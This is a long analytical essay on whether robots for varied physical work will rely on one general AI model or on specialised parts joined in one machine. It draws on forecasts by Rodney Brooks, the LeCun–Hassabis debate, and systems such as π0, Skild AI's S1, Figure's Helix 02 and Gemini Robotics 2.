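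A commenter on the 2025 essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, said that humanoids could work in separate enclosures for now, as other industrial robots do. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave the enclosure in an industrial setting, which would mean late 2027. Brooks advised the commenter not to expect it that soon.

Brooks expects manufacturers to choose an easier solution and get rid of the legs. He predicts that by about 2040 there will be plenty of robots called humanoids, but they will have wheels and one to three arms, with different designs for different jobs. Many will have two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and some will have eyes in their hands. These wheeled robots would still have to navigate, handle objects and see, so his forecast is stronger evidence against stair-climbing robots than against combining these abilities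 in one system.

In the scorecard, Brooks goes further and suggests that the new dexterity "may turn out to be special purpose". Suction grippers have become much better at picking items from jumbled piles, while hands with jointed fingers have improved very slowly. A gripper designed only for fruit, or only for clothing, could open a large market. Brooks compares this to computing, where chip designers have spent the past ten years moving the heaviest workloads from general-purpose to special-purpose chips.

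But that comparison also weakens his argument, because many of those special-purpose chips exist to run neural networks, including the most general AI models yet built. Specialised grippers could likewise share one general model, though Dream-1 so far works only across robots with two-fingered grippers.

### Moravec's paradox

Physical skills have long been hard to automate. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to play draughts like an adult, but could hardly begin to match a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

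Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has shaped large parts of the brain for both. Abstract reasoning is very recent, so people have had little time to evolve for it and find it hard. Walking feels easy because the machinery for it works without conscious effort. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues write in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the abilities most innate to people are the ones most critical to survival, and not always the simplest.

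Supporters of specialisation can argue from this that if sight and movement depend on old, dedicated machinery, a general learning method that does well on text may not make them easier to develop. The contrast remained in September 2026, when Newman wrote that virtually all visible progress in AI was in knowledge work, while physical AI was mostly confined to test facilities and demo videos.

However, a physical skill's evolutionary age is a poor guide to how hard it will be to automate. Vertebrates have walked on land for more than 300 million years, while human ancestors have made stone tools for only about three million. If older skills were harder to automate, walking would be harder than skilled handling, but legged robots already walk well and nobody has built a robot hand that can do what a toolmaker's can. The supply of data explains this difference better than evolution does.

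Specialised parts can also work together in one machine. A cat's brain has some areas specialised for vision and others for movement, and the cat uses them together when it jumps onto a shelf. If engineers copy anything from the cat, it should be this coordination between specialised parts.

### What LeCun and Hassabis meant by "general"

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made a broader attack on generality in December 2025 on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his claim that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

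Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". By "general", Hassabis meant a system whose design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He counted human brains and AI foundation models as approximate examples. He found people's invention of chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, more remarkable than their imperfect play.

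LeCun was talking about what share of possible tasks a mind can actually handle, while Hassabis was talking about what a mind could learn in principle. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv published a longer response in February 2026, arguing that limits on memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

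They also argued that specialists will win in engineering. Part of their case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, a_2)$$

where $f$ runs over every possible problem and $d_m$ is the sequence of results after $m$ different attempts. Averaged over all problems, no method does better than any other, so a method can only excel by suiting the problems it actually meets. Goldfeder and colleagues add that tasks sharing one network can interfere with each other, and that some large models avoid this by sending different inputs to different groups of parameters. They conclude that protein folding and laundry folding are jobs for two different AIs.

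The example of proteins and laundry favours specialisation because the two have almost nothing in common. The theorem covers every possible problem, and most of those have no pattern. Folding laundry and packing a box, however, both involve gravity, friction and solid objects, so a method that suits one may well suit the other. Researchers have to measure whether a shared network gains more from this common structure than it loses to interference. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that one model could match the specialists if it developed specialised parts internally, and most people would call such a model general.

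A robot that did varied human work would not need to be general in either man's sense. LeCun's example of a specialised intelligence is the human being, who walks, grasps and sees. A robot could be specialised in the same sense and still combine these abilities in one system. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that he expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent.

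The two men agreed more about the limits of the technology of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" it. Their view contradicts the expectation that general AI would arrive soon, but it doesn't support the claim that it never will.

### Forecasts with dates

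Brooks limited the forecasts he published in 2025, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, to the period up to January 2036. One forecast was that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands throughout that period. In the January 2026 scorecard he kept this prediction but added that dexterity "may improve markedly".

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a July 2026 update, Brooks keeps an older forecast that dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. He also ruled out two products before 2028: a robot that can physically help elderly people with several different tasks, and one that can carry a parcel from a van to just inside the front door. He had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and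 clutter. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 partly answers this by cleaning unfamiliar homes, but on wheeled robots that can't climb steps.

Brooks's general reason for expecting delay is that people confuse several speeds of progress. He estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another 20 years or more to come into widespread use, and hardware takes longer. He attended a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, yet in 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator, is licensed for about 4,000 driverless vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

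The history is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how far along humanoids are. Researchers have had more than 50 years since WABOT-1 and three since the first model to be called a VLA. Either way, Brooks's timetable is for technologies that do eventually arrive.

### Why a general robot might never be worth building

The more promising argument for "never" is that people could get everything they want from a general robot without building one. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this case for AI as a whole in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit, rather than the single agent with every skill that most people who imagined very capable AI had pictured. One service would develop new services as new tasks appeared, so the collection could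 be fully general even though no single agent in it had every skill.

Drexler argued that an all-purpose agent would add little to what the services could already do and would be harder to control, not that one was impossible. A household that followed this principle might have a floor cleaner, a laundry machine and a wheeled carrier, and add new devices for new chores. Brooks quotes Figure AI's chief executive, who takes the opposite view, describing much the same choice between millions of types of robot for separate tasks and one humanoid that can do millions of tasks.

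The model fits software better than it fits machines. Another copy of a translation program costs almost nothing and takes up no room, but every physical service needs motors, a battery and floor space. Brooks predicted in 2018 that the homes of elderly people would soon be "cluttered with too many robots". Many chores also need several skills at once. A robot holding a watering can in front of it has to adjust its balance as it reaches, so moving and handling can't be assigned to two machines, and engineers who put both services into one body have built an integrated system.

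The cost of bodies could still keep robots specialised. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that chips became cheap by shrinking, but that a machine that lifts real loads can't shrink nearly as much. Brooks thinks costs might eventually fall by a factor of four. Better software and more data would not remove that limit, so it is more likely than missing touch data to be a permanent obstacle. A capable body might always cost much more than a suction cup on a rail, and a warehouse that only moves boxes would still do better to buy the suction cup. In a home with dozens of occasional chores, however, the high price is a reason to buy one body and use it for all of them.

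## The case for one general model

A single robot that does dozens of occasional chores needs software that can learn them all without a new research project for each. Supporters of a general model think one network can do this. They argue from the history of AI, especially the success of language models.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His main reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Within a single project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so adding expert knowledge looks like the best way to improve results, and for a while it works. Then progress levels off, and someone else gets better results with a more general method and far more computation.

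Sutton gives four examples. In 1997, a program using deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. About 20 years later, programs that used search and learned by playing themselves did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and simple shapes.

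The essay does not mention robots or discuss where physical data would come from. In chess and Go, computation can produce the data, because the rules are exact and a program can play itself indefinitely. Walking comes close to this, since a robot can practise in a simulator. But computation alone cannot reveal the weight of a closed carton. The computational linguist Anna Rogers (2026) raises a similar doubt about language models, asking why developers have to scale up the data as well if more computation is the solution.

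Sutton's lesson is also about methods, and it leaves open how many models to train. The program that won in 1997 played only chess. A laboratory could follow Sutton's advice and still use the same learning method to train separate networks for walking and grasping. The case for one model also depends on the premise that training on many tasks together works better than training on each alone.

Sutton does not approve of how most companies train their models either. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he described language models as a way of using massive computation but also of "putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. A robot trained to copy human demonstrations also relies on human knowledge.

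Sutton is also dissatisfied with simulation. In August 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called any simulation of the world "microscopic". The interviewer objected that some newer self-driving companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators by hand. The two want machines that never stop learning on the job. Robot companies have moved partway towards this. Physical Intelligence, for example, lists a November 2025 method that improves its general models through reinforcement learning.

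### Why a generalist might beat a specialist

In *π0* (2024), Physical Intelligence supplies the premise that Sutton's essay lacks. The company calls existing robots "narrow specialists" and explains that each new skill takes a large amount of data from that particular robot doing that particular job. It thinks a general model would solve this problem, which people often cite as a reason to expect lasting specialisation. After broad training, the model would need only a little data for each new robot or task, just as a person learns a new skill by drawing on a lifetime of others. The company adds that general language models have already beaten specialised language software at the tasks that software was built for.

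Physical Intelligence expects broad training to help in three ways. Training on web data gives a model some common sense. π0 started from a model with 3 billion parameters, already trained on images and text, so it could recognise a dirty plate before it had any robot data. Varied robot data helps the robot recover when something goes wrong. π0 kept folding laundry when people interfered, and when clearing a table it sometimes shook rubbish off a plate before putting the plate in the bin. The tasks also share a physical structure, so practice at folding boxes might teach a model something about packing envelopes.

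The launch results only partly support this reasoning. Over five tasks, scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit, π0 averaged 0.88. A smaller version with 470 million parameters and no web pretraining averaged 0.31, but the gap could come from size, web knowledge or both. OpenVLA, an earlier general model, scored zero on all five tasks. A version of OpenVLA trained on data from one type of robot scored 0.34 on the easiest table-clearing task, so narrower training worked better there. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, more than π0, so size alone does not let a model benefit from varied data.

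*π0.7* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Physical Intelligence had a general model that matched the company's own fine-tuned specialist models, partly because it had trained on data those specialists had produced.

Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company that also wants a single general model, makes a more modest claim in *Introducing S1* (August 2026). It accepts that a policy trained from scratch on enough data for one task can match the best performance of a fine-tuned general model. It concludes that the main and perhaps only purpose of pretraining is to let a robot learn a new task from one or a few examples.

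S1 learns a task from a single video, without changing its parameters. On unfamiliar tasks it succeeded at 66% of the steps. A comparable model that took written instructions needed fine-tuning on about 380 demonstrations to do as well, but with 2,000 it reached 86%. A factory that will repeat one job for years may therefore still prefer to collect the 2,000 demonstrations, but a household can't do that for tasks that change every day.

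### Any robot, any task

Physical Intelligence now describes its aim as a model that will "control any robot to do any task". The company says people building robots should be able to send requests to an existing model, as software developers do with language models when they build apps that understand text (Physical Intelligence, 2026). It opened a test version of such a service in October 2026.

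Two of Physical Intelligence's partners already use its models at work. Weave's robots fold laundry, and Ultra's pack online orders. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the pretraining data, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by half. But the test used Weave's data on Weave's own task, so it doesn't show that folding laundry helps Ultra's robots pack orders, which is what a single general model would need.

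Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* uses almost the same phrase, "The intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". The layer consists of several models. One plans the steps and talks to people, and another, a vision-language-action model (VLA), moves the robot. The company says each has "a specialist role" within one system. Parada reports that a lighter version of the VLA can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* adds that, by Google DeepMind's own figures, the robots remain slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

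Skild AI takes the idea of one model for any robot most literally. In *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), it argues that a controller trained on one body memorises a way of moving that body, like a student who memorises the answers to a test. Skild AI trained its own controller on 100,000 different simulated robots, far too many to memorise. The controller is given no description of its current body and has to infer it from a record of its recent movements and their results, which serves as a prompt.

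To test this, the team shortened the legs of a four-legged robot by removing the joints below the thigh. Under the general controller, the robot stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then began to walk by swinging its thighs widely. Under a controller trained only for one robot, it flipped over. In a test of the general controller with one knee locked, the robot shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking within two or three seconds.

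Academic work also supports a general model. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai et al.) trained a separate walking policy for each of about 1,000 simulated bodies, then trained one network to imitate all of those policies. Including more bodies made the network better at controlling new ones, and it also worked on real robots it had never trained on.

These experiments are strong evidence that one model can control walking in many different bodies, but they do not test whether it can also control hands. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) describes a system that covers both, but with two levels. A slower policy handles manipulation and navigation, and a faster one converts its commands into joint angles and motor torques. The company's published results for S1 are all in manipulation, and it says it reached them by "transferring our lessons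 learned" from its earlier walking model. Engineers there applied a method from one field to the other, which brings the fields closer but is not the same as one network learning both skills.

### What do the skills have in common?

Companies that want to build a general model disagree about what it should learn first. Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind start with knowledge from the internet. Generalist, the maker of GEN-1, starts with physical interaction. Generalist (2026) states that it trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, and that the model is not a vision-language model "with robot actions bolted on". It calls vision-language training a "helpful crutch" for teams without enough robot data, and says the same of video. This criticism comes from a company that says its team co-invented vision-language-action models (VLAs).

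Generalist pretrained GEN-1 without robot data, using only recordings from devices worn by people. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the company says that the newer model's ability to learn from a single demonstration emerged from pretraining on physical data, although nobody trained the model to do this. Skild AI, by contrast, designed S1's training to produce that ability.

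Skild AI is harsher about web knowledge. It compares robot models built on vision-language models to a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it, because developers add only a small amount of real robot data, less than 1%, to a model that contains no information about actions. Skild AI says such robots can pick up unfamiliar objects but lack physical common sense. Yet Skild AI itself planned to pretrain on simulation and internet video, and Generalist considers video a crutch too.

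Other researchers think the common element is the ability to predict how a scene will change. The Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* describes a system by Yilun Du and collaborators that, before the robot acts, uses video to predict what might happen. A model that can predict how a towel will fall is useful for any robot arm that handles towels.

Each answer would bring different fields together. Web knowledge links vision to grasping because it helps a robot find and identify what it should pick up, but it contains little about keeping balance. Recordings of people's hands also contain little about balance. Skild AI's training on simulated bodies unifies walking across robots but does not cover handling objects such as towels. Prediction is the broadest candidate, since a stumbling robot and a slipping glass obey the same physics, though video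 shows the motion and not the forces. A model could therefore be very general in the sense its makers care about and still leave out one of the three fields.

The companies are starting to combine these methods and data sources. π0.7 uses web pretraining, robot data and human video, and can also take images of the next intermediate goal from a separate prediction model. Pooling the data gave poor results, so the team labelled recordings with details such as speed and quality, which let the model learn from clumsy attempts without copying their flaws. Generalist has also been combining ideas from VLAs and prediction models for over a year, and suggests that most choices between two approaches become a question of "how much of each" to use.

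### Are robots like language models?

Most of these companies expect robotics to repeat what happened with language. Skild AI says that robotics has been "stuck in the BERT era", referring to a language model published in 2019 that needed fine-tuning for every new use. Generalist compares GEN-1.5 to GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The comparison supports a forecast only if robotics has conditions like those that let language models improve so quickly, including plentiful data, a common format for actions and an easy way to measure progress.

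Companies disagree about whether they have enough data. In 2024 Physical Intelligence wrote that robotics had no equivalent of the web. Skild AI argued in July 2025 that a true general model needs trillions of examples, more than real robots could supply in the near future. Four months later, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* included a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Generalist had found that errors fell predictably with more pretraining data, according to

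$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the error in predicting the next movement on a task after fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the task. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for instance, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21%, and a hundred times as much by 37%. More data keeps helping, but each further improvement costs more than the last. Model size matters too, as models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving while those with 6 or 7 billion continued. For short handling tasks, the data condition is close to being met. For the full range of physical work, it is not.

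The second condition, a common format for actions, is partly met. Every language model produces text from a fixed list of tokens, but a robot needs precise continuous movements. π0 produces them with a technique called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a recorded run of movements $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network learns to predict $A - \varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control the robot, it starts with noise and follows its predictions in small steps until it has a movement to carry out. This produces up to 50 commands a second.

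This solves the problem of precision, but the numbers still mean different things on different robots. Engineers work around this by including labels in π0.7's training data for whether a command refers to joint angles or the gripper's position, while S1 translates a video of a person into movements for its own arms. These methods work well among two-armed robots. A format that covers hands, wheels and legs equally well is much less developed, although Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid's legs and fingers with one model.

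Robotics differs most from language in how hard its models are to evaluate. A developer can check a language model on thousands of questions in minutes, but testing a robot properly takes a real robot, real objects and someone to put everything back afterwards. Generalist uses prediction error as a substitute, and blind tests on real robots showed the same trend. But prediction error alone can mislead when there is more than one good way to do a task. If half the demonstrations reach to the left of a cup and half to the right, the movement with the lowest average error goes straight into the cup. Generalist therefore measures whether a model picks one of the options instead of averaging them, as well as its prediction error.

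According to NVIDIA, Skild AI tests its models in simulation before using them on real robots. This is cheaper, but any mistakes in how the simulator handles contact carry over. Skild's 66% score for S1 comes from its own private set of tasks, so other laboratories can't easily compare their models with it. The score also counts each step separately, and people stepped in after failures so that the remaining steps could still count. A robot that had a 66% chance at each step and could not recover from a failure would finish a ten-step job without help less than 2% of the time. S1 should do better than that because it often tries again after a mistake, but the published score doesn't measure how often it would finish the job alone.

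## The case for separate parts joined in one machine

Several companies that promise a single model for all robots put two or three networks in each machine. Skild AI's system has a slower policy above a faster one, and Google DeepMind pairs a model that plans with one that controls movement. Supporters of separate parts expect this division to last, because a robot's jobs differ too much for one network to do them all well. They see specialisation as a stage on the way to a system that integrates separate parts.

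Engineers used to write one controller for walking and another for handling, with a program that switched between the two, so the robot walked, stopped, steadied itself, reached, grasped and walked on. These handovers are slow and brittle, as Figure complains in *Introducing Helix 02*. The company also explains why the two skills are hard to separate: "Lift something and your balance changes; step forward and your reach changes." Newer robots mostly divide the work by speed instead of by skill.

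### Three speeds in one robot

A robot with three layers would divide the watering-can job roughly as follows. A slow model takes in the instruction and the camera images, works out which object is the can, and passes down the current step, such as walking to the table. A faster model combines that step with the latest images and sets a target for each joint. A very fast controller then reads the joint sensors and the tilt of the body, and drives the motors so that the robot follows the targets without falling over. The controller does this without any information about the can, and the slow model has no information about the joints.

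Figure's humanoids have all three layers, which the company calls System 2, System 1 and System 0. The first two names come from psychology, where they refer to slow and fast thinking.

| Layer | Job | Updates per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction | 7 to 9 | 7 billion |
| System 1 | Turns images and other sensor readings into joint targets | 200 | 80 million |
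| System 0 | Follows the targets and keeps the robot balanced | 1,000 | 10 million |

The sizes of the upper two networks, and System 2's rate, come from Figure's *Helix*, which describes an earlier version that controlled only the upper body. Figure did not update those numbers when it announced Helix 02.

A model's speed depends largely on its size. At two bytes per parameter, System 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, and the processor has to read all of it to produce one output. If the robot's onboard memory delivers 200 gigabytes a second (an illustrative figure), each reading takes 70 milliseconds, which allows at most 14 outputs a second. On the same hardware, reading System 1 takes less than a millisecond and reading System 0 takes about 0.1 milliseconds. A model large enough to recognise almost anything in a kitchen is therefore too slow to control the motors, at least on a chip that a robot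 can carry.

#### What half a second does to a falling robot

Roboticists measure how close a robot is to falling with the capture point, the spot on the ground where it would have to put its weight to come to rest. If the robot does nothing, the distance $d$ from its present point of support to the capture point grows exponentially:

$$d(t) = d_0\, e^{\omega t}, \qquad d_0 = x_0 + \frac{v_0}{\omega}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/h}$$

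Here $x_0$ is how far the centre of mass is already in front of the point of support, $v_0$ is its forward speed, $h$ is its height and $g$ is the strength of gravity. For a height of 1 metre, $\omega$ is about 3.1 per second.

If a nudge makes an upright robot start to tip forwards at 10 centimetres a second, its capture point is 3.2 centimetres in front of its point of support. The robot can stop itself just by pressing its toes down if they reach 10 centimetres in front of that support. Five milliseconds later, when System 1 produces its next output, the capture point's distance has hardly changed. After 125 milliseconds, about the gap between System 2's outputs, it has grown to 4.7 centimetres. After roughly 0.37 seconds the capture point passes the toes, and pressing down no longer helps.

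With a delay of half a second, the capture point is 15 centimetres away and the robot has to take a step. The robot keeps tipping while its foot is in the air. If the foot needs 0.4 seconds to land, it has to come down 53 centimetres ahead, compared with 11 centimetres if the robot had stepped at once. A nudge twice as hard doubles these distances, and few humanoids could step more than a metre in 0.4 seconds.

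This calculation doesn't explain why System 0 needs 1,000 updates a second. The four-legged robot ANYmal climbed stairs with a policy that ran at 50 updates a second on top of a simple motor controller. Very fast loops help mainly during contact, because forces change within milliseconds when a foot lands or a plate touches a shelf.

Delays of half a second or more are normal in the upper layers. In the humanoid experiment by Chen and colleagues, the vision-language-action model (VLA) planned 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, and made a new plan only after the robot had carried out the previous one. Without the separate controller underneath, the robot could have fallen before the model produced its next plan.

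### Helix 02

Figure trained the original Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated work. Its engineers showed short clips of the work to a vision-language model and prompted it to write the instruction that would have produced each action. System 2 started as an open-source model already trained on internet data, while System 1's vision component was first trained in simulation.

System 2 sends System 1 a list of numbers whose meanings no engineer chose. During training, the software compared System 1's movements with the human operator's and adjusted both networks to reduce the error, so System 2 learned to send whatever helped System 1 move correctly. System 1 produces 22 to 29 commands for each new list, so it is always working from slightly old information. Figure added a matching delay during training so that System 1 would learn to work with the delay.

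System 0 arrived with Helix 02 in January 2026, and Figure trained it in a different way. It learned by trial and error to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, in more than 200,000 simulated environments with randomised physics. Nvidia used much the same method for its SONIC controller. Figure says the 10-million-parameter network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Helix 02 therefore still depends on two traditions of robot learning, even though the company describes it as "a single neural system".

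The bigger change was to System 1, which now sets targets for the legs as well as the hands. It uses images from the head and palms, fingertip touch readings, and the position of every joint. In the main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, performing 61 actions over four minutes with no human help. With its hands full, it shut a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. A walking controller that accepts only a speed and a direction cannot take such commands, so the demonstration is good evidence that controlling the legs and arms together adds something useful.

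Other videos show the robot picking a single pill out of a box and pushing exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. Figure published no success rates with these videos, so outsiders can't tell how often the robot fails at these tasks. Figure has since tested a newer version, Helix 2.5, in homes.

### Gemini Robotics 2

The parts of Google DeepMind's system are easier to separate. Its reasoning model is a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash with extra training on robotics problems, and it outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers give the model a list of tools, which can include a VLA or a navigation program, and it selects which to call and when. The company had already paired a reasoning model with an action model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025).

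Because the instructions are text, a developer can replace the layer below without retraining the one above. Hansen and Xu's team tested the reasoning model with a real VLA, with a simulated one, and with a person steering the robot remotely. They also connected it to Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, which fetched a bag of popcorn using its own navigation and arm software. The strongest practical argument for separate parts is that developers can add better reasoning to robots already in use, and a robot maker can improve its robot's walking without changing the language model.

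#### How well it works

The watering-can demonstration used Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid. WIRED reports that Google DeepMind trained the system on teleoperation, video and simulation.

Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the company's measured success rates for Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, sealed a ziplock bag in 40% and completed a dustpan task in 32%. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot must first line it up with the socket's thread.

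In a test with a different pair of hands, Apollo 2 picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. The robot has to bend or crouch furthest to reach the floor, so the low score may mean that combining balance with handling is still difficult, though objects on the floor may also be harder to see. A pair of fixed arms with two-fingered grippers, running the same trained model, succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertions. The tasks were different, but the result fits Brooks's view that simple grippers will remain more dependable than hands for some time.

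A reasoning layer can make up for some of this unreliability by noticing a failure and ordering another attempt. If each attempt at tying the bag has a 44% chance of success and a failure does no damage, the chance of succeeding within three attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.44)^3 \approx 0.82$$

That assumes the attempts are independent and the reasoning model always recognises a failure. In practice, a bag torn on one attempt is still torn on the next, and the model makes mistakes. When asked to sort video frames into five bands by how much of the task was complete, it was right 57.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 20%. But it found the moment when a key event happened with 91.3% accuracy.

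Brooks warned that cutting the power to a balancing robot may make it fall. Layers also help with this safety problem. Hansen and Xu report that their model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. If the upper layers can halt the task while the balance controller keeps running, the robot can stop without collapsing, though this doesn't protect anyone if the balance controller fails.

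#### Does the action model drive the legs?

In the announcement of Gemini Robotics 2, Parada writes that the action model controls humanoids "from feet to fingertips", but does not explain how it controls the legs. The model might set a target for every leg joint, as Helix 02's System 1 does, or it might set only a walking speed and leave the legs to another controller.

Evidence from related models suggests that a separate controller handles balance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends low-level controllers for "balance and force control" with the smaller version of the action model, and puts whole-body control outside that model's tested scope. Chen and colleagues used an on-device Gemini model with this kind of controller, although on a different humanoid, the Unitree G1. However, in its description of Gemini Robotics 2.5, the company says the action model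 balances the robot's centre of gravity as it steps and squats, but does not explain how. Even if the newer models set targets for the legs, a faster controller probably keeps the robot upright between those targets.

### Making the parts fit

Brooks feared that researchers had divided the problem wrongly and that the finished parts would not fit together. Chen and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. The same VLA commands could produce different movements, depending on how closely the controller followed them, how long the signals took and what the robot was touching. Demonstrations didn't fully prepare the VLA for this, because a person steered the robot in them, and the VLA made different mistakes from that person.

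They solved this by letting the assembled robot practise. In each round it attempted each task 100 times, and a scoring model calibrated with 100 human judgements rated the movements. The software then compared each short run of movements with others that had started from similar situations, and marked the top 30% as good and the rest as bad. They fine-tuned the VLA on all the runs and their marks, then prompted it to produce only good movements. The robot reached its near-perfect success rate after two rounds.

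The VLA learned to work with that controller, and Chen and colleagues did not need to merge the two networks. They tested only three tabletop tasks, so the result doesn't show whether practice would fix the fit between parts in a whole kitchen. But it suggests that a bad fit can be an ordinary engineering problem, which takes some robot time to fix and doesn't require a new theory of intelligence.

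### Turning specialists into one student

Engineers can also train specialists first and then combine what they have learned in a single network. This is called distillation. Each specialist, or teacher, becomes good at one kind of movement, and a student network then learns to imitate all of them. A simple version of the training goal is

$$\min_\theta \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_k}\left[\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - \pi_k(s) \rVert^2\right]$$

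where $\pi_k(s)$ is the command that teacher $k$ would give in situation $s$, $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the student's command, and $D_k$ is the set of situations that teacher $k$ handles. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make the differences small. Often the student controls the simulated robot while the teachers supply the right answers, so the student also learns how to recover from its own mistakes.

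Each teacher can have a scoring rule suited to its own job. A rule that rewards smooth, careful movement helps a robot carry a heavy box but hinders it when jumping. The student avoids this conflict because it only has to copy the teachers.

The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre used distillation for Hi-WBC, a whole-body controller released in November 2026. 赵 (2026) reports in *北京人形发布通用全身控制模型 推动人形机器人迈向真实作业* that separate teachers for skills such as running and jumping, carrying, and crossing obstacles pass their abilities to one main policy. The centre says the robot can add a skill this way without losing its old ones.

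Hi-WBC also uses recorded human movement as a guide and departs from it when conditions require. It estimates the weight of a load from the current in the joint motors, without a force sensor, and shifts the robot's posture to compensate. On steps and slopes it changes where the robot puts its feet. In the centre's demonstration, filmed in one take, several robots tidied a meeting room by moving chairs, carrying rubbish bags and squatting to pick up balls of paper. 赵 gives no success rates and says that most humanoids in the industry have not got beyond laboratories and exhibitions.

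*Athena-WBC* (2026) tests a similar method and finds that a single student network, trained from several teachers, performs about as well as specialists in balance and fast movements. On difficult balancing movements, the student succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the balance specialist. On fast movements, it succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the fast-movement specialist.

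The same results raise doubts about whether the specialists were necessary. A single policy trained on everything, without the usual penalty for jerky movement, succeeded on 98.8% of the fast movements and 93.6% of the balancing ones, at least as good as each specialist at its own type of movement. The balance specialist's advantage was precision, with an average joint error of 76 millimetres against the single policy's 81.

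Distillation has so far combined skills that were already similar. The teachers in both projects control a humanoid's whole body by sending the same kinds of commands to the same motors. A teacher that identifies ripe apples in photographs produces no motor commands for the student to copy, so combining vision with movement requires another method, such as starting from a pretrained vision network.

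### Specialisation inside one network

A single network can have specialised parts too. In a mixture-of-experts layer, engineers replace one large block of the network with several smaller ones, called experts, and add a small router that chooses between them. For an input $x$, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i$ is an expert, $T(x)$ is the short list of experts that the router has picked for this input, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight it gives each one. Training adjusts the router and the experts together. With eight experts and two in use at a time, the network can store far more than it has to compute at each step. Hi-WBC uses this design as well, and the separation should help to protect old skills, because training on a new one can leave some of the experts mostly unchanged.

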